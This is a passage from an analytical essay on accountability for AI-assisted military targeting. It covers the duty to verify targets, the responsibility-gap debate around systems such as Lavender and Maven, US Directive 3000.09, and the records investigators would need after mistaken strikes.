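Military law can punish lesser faults. The US military's criminal code, for example, covers negligent dereliction of duty, and commanders can reprimand or dismiss staff without a trial. The CIA used this kind of administrative discipline after the Belgrade bombing.

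### Verifying a record that others assembled

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means what is practically possible given the circumstances, including military needs, so the law does not require perfect information.

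The officer who gives final approval can rely on other people's work, because no commander could interview every source or remeasure every coordinate. But relying on a record is reasonable only if the officer has some basis for trusting it, such as a recent image, a second source or knowledge of how staff checked it. A person who just reads the same record again has a b close to 1 in the common-cause formula, so their approval adds hardly any verification.

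How much checking is feasible depends on the target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to check, but the building in Minab was a fixed target, so planners could have checked it against a recent image.

Lavender's targets were between these cases. A person might leave home at any moment, which limited the time for a final check of the location. But analysts could have checked whether the person was a militant before the tracking began, since that did not change from minute to minute. At ten minutes per name, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have checked all 37,000 in about eight days. An officer who defended the quick approvals told +972, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." That may have been true for the officer, who did not control the number of analysts or the number of targets superiors demanded.

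Feasibility should therefore be judged separately for each level of command. An officer with 20 seconds to approve each target can do little more than the procedure allows, but must still stop if the evidence is obviously wrong. The commander who set that limit had other choices, such as attacking fewer people or finding more analysts. If armed forces could use a lack of time they had created as an excuse, they could avoid the duty to verify by raising their quotas for attacks.

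The duty also covers the choice of weapon. Planners must take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm even when the expected deaths are below a limit. In the invented case with two bombs, they would need a good reason to use the one likely to kill ten more people. Keeping guided bombs for a more dangerous enemy might be a good reason, but only if somebody weighed it against those ten lives. If the software had offered only the unguided bomb because stocks of guided bombs were low, planners would not have seen that choice.

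### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied the phrase "responsibility gap" to machines that learn. Robert Sparrow extended the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he imagined a fully autonomous weapon that commits an atrocity. Its programmers could not predict what it would learn, its commander could not control its choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, so using such a weapon would be unethical.

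People approve the proposals that Lavender and Maven make, so neither is a weapon of that kind. But in linked systems, the argument goes, approval can become too cursory to make the person giving it responsible. B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". B. also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier", which suggests that the software changed how officers felt about their decisions. If engineers leave the decision to officers and officers leave it to the software, everyone can sincerely believe that someone else is responsible for it.

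In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published during the 2026 review of the Pentagon's rules, a Pentagon official says that the person operating an AI tool and that person's superiors must answer for its lawful use, and that the software cannot be held responsible. An Israeli colonel who ran a military AI centre made a similar point in a 2023 lecture, saying that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Marcus Schulzke develops the argument more fully in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). Armed forces already divide responsibility among soldiers, commanders, designers and civilian leaders, and Schulzke argues that they can do the same for autonomous weapons.

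These claims are partly about different things. Saying that the operator and the chain of command are responsible makes their duty clear, but it does not give a prosecutor evidence of what any of them knew. Sparrow's argument does not fully apply to a system whose users have measured its error rate. The officers could not predict which of Lavender's names would be wrong, but they knew that about one in ten would be, and someone made an ordinary human decision to accept that.

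Responsibility seems to move towards the people who set the thresholds, limits, staffing levels and time allowed for decisions. The gap in responsibility is in criminal law, where a careless institution can kill many civilians without any one person having the intent that a war crime requires. The same gap existed in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which involved no AI. Linked systems can widen it by dividing knowledge among more people and increasing the number of strikes, but better records would narrow it.

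Blaming the operator is probably not a fair way to fill the gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready may be an example. Always holding the last human responsible would be simple, but it would give the people who design the procedure little reason to improve it.

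Designers have more limited responsibility. A company that knowingly hides a defect might face a lawsuit or lose its contract, but selling imperfect software is generally far from enough to make it complicit in a war crime. Recent US policy also reduces suppliers' control over how the military uses their products. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The armed forces have good reasons for wanting this, but a government that insists on sole control of a system has little basis for blaming the supplier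 for how it is used.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

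On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described it the same way in the week of the deadline. No revised text appears to be public.

The 2023 directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which certainly leaves out an ordinary ammunition forecast and probably leaves out a planning tool such as Thunderforge. Maven is harder to classify. The definition of semi-autonomous weapon systems includes those that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators and prioritise selected ones, and Maven does similar work. But the definition covers only weapon systems, a term the directive takes from the Pentagon's dictionary, which has defined it as one or more weapons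 together with the related equipment, services and people they need. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is related equipment, or that Maven is a separate system that only sends messages to weapons.

If Maven did count as a semi-autonomous weapon system, the directive would require realistic tests and data sources that relevant staff can understand and audit. Those rules would have been useful in Minab. Maven would not need the senior officials' approval that most autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding, because semi-autonomous systems are exempt. The directive might still not cover the supply tool that gave Maven data on which shells were available.

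The directive's 2023 text repeatedly covers AI inside weapons and requires staff to test it. NOTUS's report that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific tests for it is therefore too broad, though it is closer to the truth for decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June order, proposes treating an AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, and acknowledges that this would need a new definition. That would suit linked systems, but the Pentagon would have to decide where the chain starts. If the chain included every source that could change the choice of target or weapon, even weather forecasts might be part of it.

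Even for weapons, the Pentagon's main standard is vague. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive explains neither what level is appropriate nor who decides. A fixed minimum review time would be a poor substitute, because some targets need more thought than others. The Pentagon could still require that the people approving targets have independent evidence and enough time to use it.

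The directive also adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which staff remain responsible for their use of AI, and its methods and data must be traceable. Under the heading "Accountability", the June memorandum makes commanders accountable for respecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but that passage does not address mistaken strikes abroad.

Congress has considered going further. NOTUS described a Senate version of the annual defence bill that would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would cover decision support directly, though it uses the directive's vague phrase. The bill would also require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a separate proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set rules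 for reviewing and verifying both autonomous weapons and AI capabilities.

### The records an investigator would need

An investigator who has only the final target and the approver's name cannot establish what the approver had reason to believe. Five further records would help.

| Record | What it should contain | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data versions | Each target, stock and no-strike record as it stood at approval, with its age | Whether a warning or correction had arrived |
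| Model versions | The software, training data, thresholds and limits in force | Who had accepted a higher error rate |
| Options shown | Everything on the approver's screen, in order, with any warnings | Whether the approver saw that the data were old |
| Options rejected | Targets, weapons and delays that people or software ruled out, with reasons | Whether a less harmful attack was possible |
| Time spent | When the approver opened the target, which evidence they opened and when they decided | Whether the approver could have checked it |

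Rejected options are the easiest to overlook. In the case with two bombs, the screen might show only the unguided bomb because the supply tool had already removed the guided one. A recording of the screen would make the officer's choice look reasonable. The investigator would also need the supply tool's record, including the stock figure it used, to discover that a guided bomb was in the depot.

The time an officer takes to approve a strike does not reliably show how carefully they reviewed it. An officer who has watched a missile launcher all morning may need only twenty seconds to approve another strike on it, while a recorded hour may include time away from the desk. If commanders punished short review times, staff would soon learn to leave the approval window open. A record of which images and reports the officer opened is better evidence, though it cannot prove that the officer thought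 about them.

Limited storage is a weak reason for not keeping these records. If each approval record took 20 megabytes, the records for the 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days of the Iran war would take 260 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Recording every step of every agent, so that investigators could replay a decision, would take much more space. But a force could keep full records for strikes and shorter ones for routine work such as ordering rations.

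Secrecy is a better reason for caution, because an enemy who obtained the archive would learn how the force chooses targets. Commanders may also fear that a detailed record will be used against them. Yet the same record could clear an officer who checked a recent image and made a reasonable mistake, since without it, it may be impossible to tell that officer from one who checked nothing.

Someone who took no part in the strike also needs to keep the records. The NGC2 prototype showed that a platform can reach soldiers without logs of what its users do, and a headquarters that controls its own logs can lose or edit them. A system could send a sealed copy of each record to an inspector general or a military court at the moment of approval, before anyone knows whether the strike will go wrong. For a strike with allies, each state would need to keep its part of the record under a common reference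 number. Otherwise, investigators might find an approval in one country but be unable to trace the data behind it in another.

The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and analysing malfunctions, but its published orders never use the term. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may use it. Until the Pentagon publishes a rule on what staff must save and for how long, families in a case like Minab will have to depend on whatever the system was designed to record.
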